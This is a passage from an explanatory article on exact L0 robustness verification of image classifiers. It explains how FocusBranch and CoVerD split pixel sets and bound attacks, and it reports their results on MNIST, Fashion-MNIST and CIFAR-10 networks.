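However, the linear functions are still approximate. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the new bound to whole images at k = 1, they could not prove robustness for any of the 61 CIFAR-10 images that Calzone had shown to be robust. On MNIST, they proved it for 94 of 97 robust images with a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from the whole previous layer, but for none of 94 with a large convolutional network.

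Inside CoVerD, the same bound works much better because the sets have at most 200 pixels. In tests on random sets, its success rate was always at least as high as the old check's and often higher, especially for large sets, and each check took about the same time. CoVerD can therefore start with larger sets. On its hardest benchmarks, the change made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

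### FocusBranch and changes outside the set

CoVerD's sets must contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. Each of its subproblems, or nodes, consists of a focus set S and a level l, and covers all attacks that change at most k pixels in total and at most k − l pixels outside S. An attack that changes exactly k pixels must therefore change at least l pixels inside S. At level k, every changed pixel must be inside the set, as in CoVerD. At level 1 with a single pixel in the set, the node covers every attack that changes this pixel and any k − 1 others.

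Proving safety at a low level can save an enormous number of checks. For an MNIST image at k = 5, level 1 has only 784 nodes, each with one pixel. If all of them are safe, so is the prediction, and the verifier does not have to check larger groups of pixels.

To bound a node, FocusBranch first takes the l most damaging pixels in S, then the k − l most damaging of all the remaining pixels, whether inside S or not. Suppose that in an image with six pixels, the predicted class leads by 6 on the clean image, and that changing each pixel can reduce this lead by at most:

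| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest damage | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At k = 2, the two most damaging pixels can reduce the lead by 7, so the bound for the whole image fails. FocusBranch then tries the six single pixels at level 1. For pixel 3, the reduction is at most 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, so its node is safe, as are the nodes for pixels 4 and 6. The nodes for pixels 1, 2 and 5 fail.

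The next step adds a second pixel to each failed node and raises the level to 2. The pair {1, 3} needs no check, because the safe node for pixel 3 already covers it. Of the three remaining pairs, {2, 5} is safe, with a reduction of 5.5, while {1, 2} and {1, 5} go to the MILP solver. In practice, FocusBranch recomputes the damage for every node, and this damage usually shrinks as the node allows fewer attacks, so the solver may have less to do.

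This pruning is very effective when few pixels are dangerous. If 78 of the 784 single-pixel nodes in an MNIST image fail, only 3,003 of the 306,936 pairs remain to be checked.

FocusBranch splits a node in one of two ways. When the focus set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds a pixel. When the set is larger, it keeps the level and covers the set with smaller sets, so that each group of l pixels from the original set lies in at least one of them. Calzone and CoVerD split their sets this second way at level k.

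FocusBranch chooses its starting level separately for each image. It samples nodes of different sizes and levels, estimates how often their bounds succeed and how long they take, and picks the level with the lowest predicted total time. Deng and colleagues tested this choice on 70 images with a fully connected network at k = 5. FocusBranch verified 61 images when it chose the level this way, compared with 49 when it always started at level 0 and 56 when it always started at level k.

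### Results for up to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, using 100 MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images for each of the 11 smaller ones. They removed images that the network misclassified and images with a known successful attack within the budget. Most of these attacks came from σ-zero, and some came from the verifiers. The remaining images are the candidates. Each verifier had 30 minutes per image on a server with four H100 graphics processors.

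At k = 5, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidates on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. CoVerD with the L0 bound, the strongest earlier verifier, managed 42.5% and 61.4%. These averages cover only the images that FocusBranch verified, so they leave out the runs that reached the time limit. The table combines the 11 smaller networks:

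| Pixel budget k | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the L0 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 (100%) | 940 (100%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

Both verifiers settle every candidate at k = 3, though FocusBranch is faster. The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are therefore equal, which gives its exact value on these images. This value is between 84% and 94% for the nine MNIST networks, and is 66% and 68% for the two Fashion-MNIST networks. At larger budgets, some candidates remain unsettled, so there is a gap between the bounds.

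Percentages of candidates are higher than certified accuracy, which is calculated over all test images. At k = 5, FocusBranch certified between 47 and 72 of the 100 images on each MNIST network. Levine and Feizi's ablation classifier certified at least half of MNIST images at k = 8, so voting can certify against larger budgets even on MNIST, the dataset that suits exact verification best.

Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from engineering, because it checks many nodes at once on each graphics processor and CoVerD does not. Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests on one processor with all parallel work turned off. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified 292 images, compared with 197 for CoVerD with the L0 bound, and was 5.5 times as fast on images that both verified. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 and CoVerD verified 155, at about the same speed.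 FocusBranch also had to plan from far fewer samples in this test, and results near the time limit varied between runs.

The low levels that help so much on fully connected networks rarely help on convolutional ones. In a convolutional network, the bound on a unit may depend on only a small patch of the image. If even one change can fall outside the focus set, the bound has to cover the case where that change hits the most damaging pixel in the patch, which makes the bound much looser. On these networks, FocusBranch therefore almost always starts at level k, where it works much like CoVerD.

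The results also depend on the network. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained in a way meant to make L0 proofs easier, and one of these five is a retrained version of the sixth. At k = 5, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 candidates on the retrained version and 47 of 68 on the original.

Of the images that FocusBranch verified, 92.6% did not need the MILP solver. Deng and colleagues also gave the solver the whole problem, including the limit on the number of changed pixels. Over the four budgets, the solver on its own verified 1,245 candidates on fully connected networks, about as many as CoVerD with the L0 bound (1,235) but fewer than FocusBranch (1,599). It verified none on convolutional networks.

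A bug in the program that computes a proof can also make the proof wrong. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a program for computing linear bounds, out of their comparison because it certified some images as robust that had known adversarial versions. The mathematics was sound, but the code for L0 attacks assumed input values between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used rescaled inputs.

### What keeps the networks small

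The 11 networks in the table have between 384 and 4,504 neurons. Deng and colleagues also tested two larger networks, but only at k = 3 and on ten images each. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, with a limit of one hour per image, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates in 13 minutes on average. On the only CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,852 neurons, it verified four of five candidates in five minutes on average. Most of the adversarial training experiments use far larger networks. The first layer of a PreAct ResNet-18 alone produces 65,536 values for a CIFAR-10 image.

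Larger networks are difficult to verify mainly because the linear bounds become looser from layer to layer. With loose bounds, only small sets pass the check, so the verifier needs many more sets, and more of the smallest ones go to the MILP solver. The MILP problems also get larger, since more units may switch on or off. On the 34,688-neuron network, FocusBranch already relies heavily on MILP at k = 3. Colour images add to the difficulty because an attacker who changes three pixels can choose nine values freely.

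The number of pixel groups also grows quickly. An ImageNet image has about 2.7 × 10²¹ groups of five pixels, roughly a billion times as many as an MNIST image. The largest budget in these exact proofs is six pixels, on greyscale images, whereas the usual test budget on CIFAR-10 is 20. Deng and colleagues suggest combining their search with tighter bounds, which would let it settle larger sets at once, but each bound would take longer to compute.
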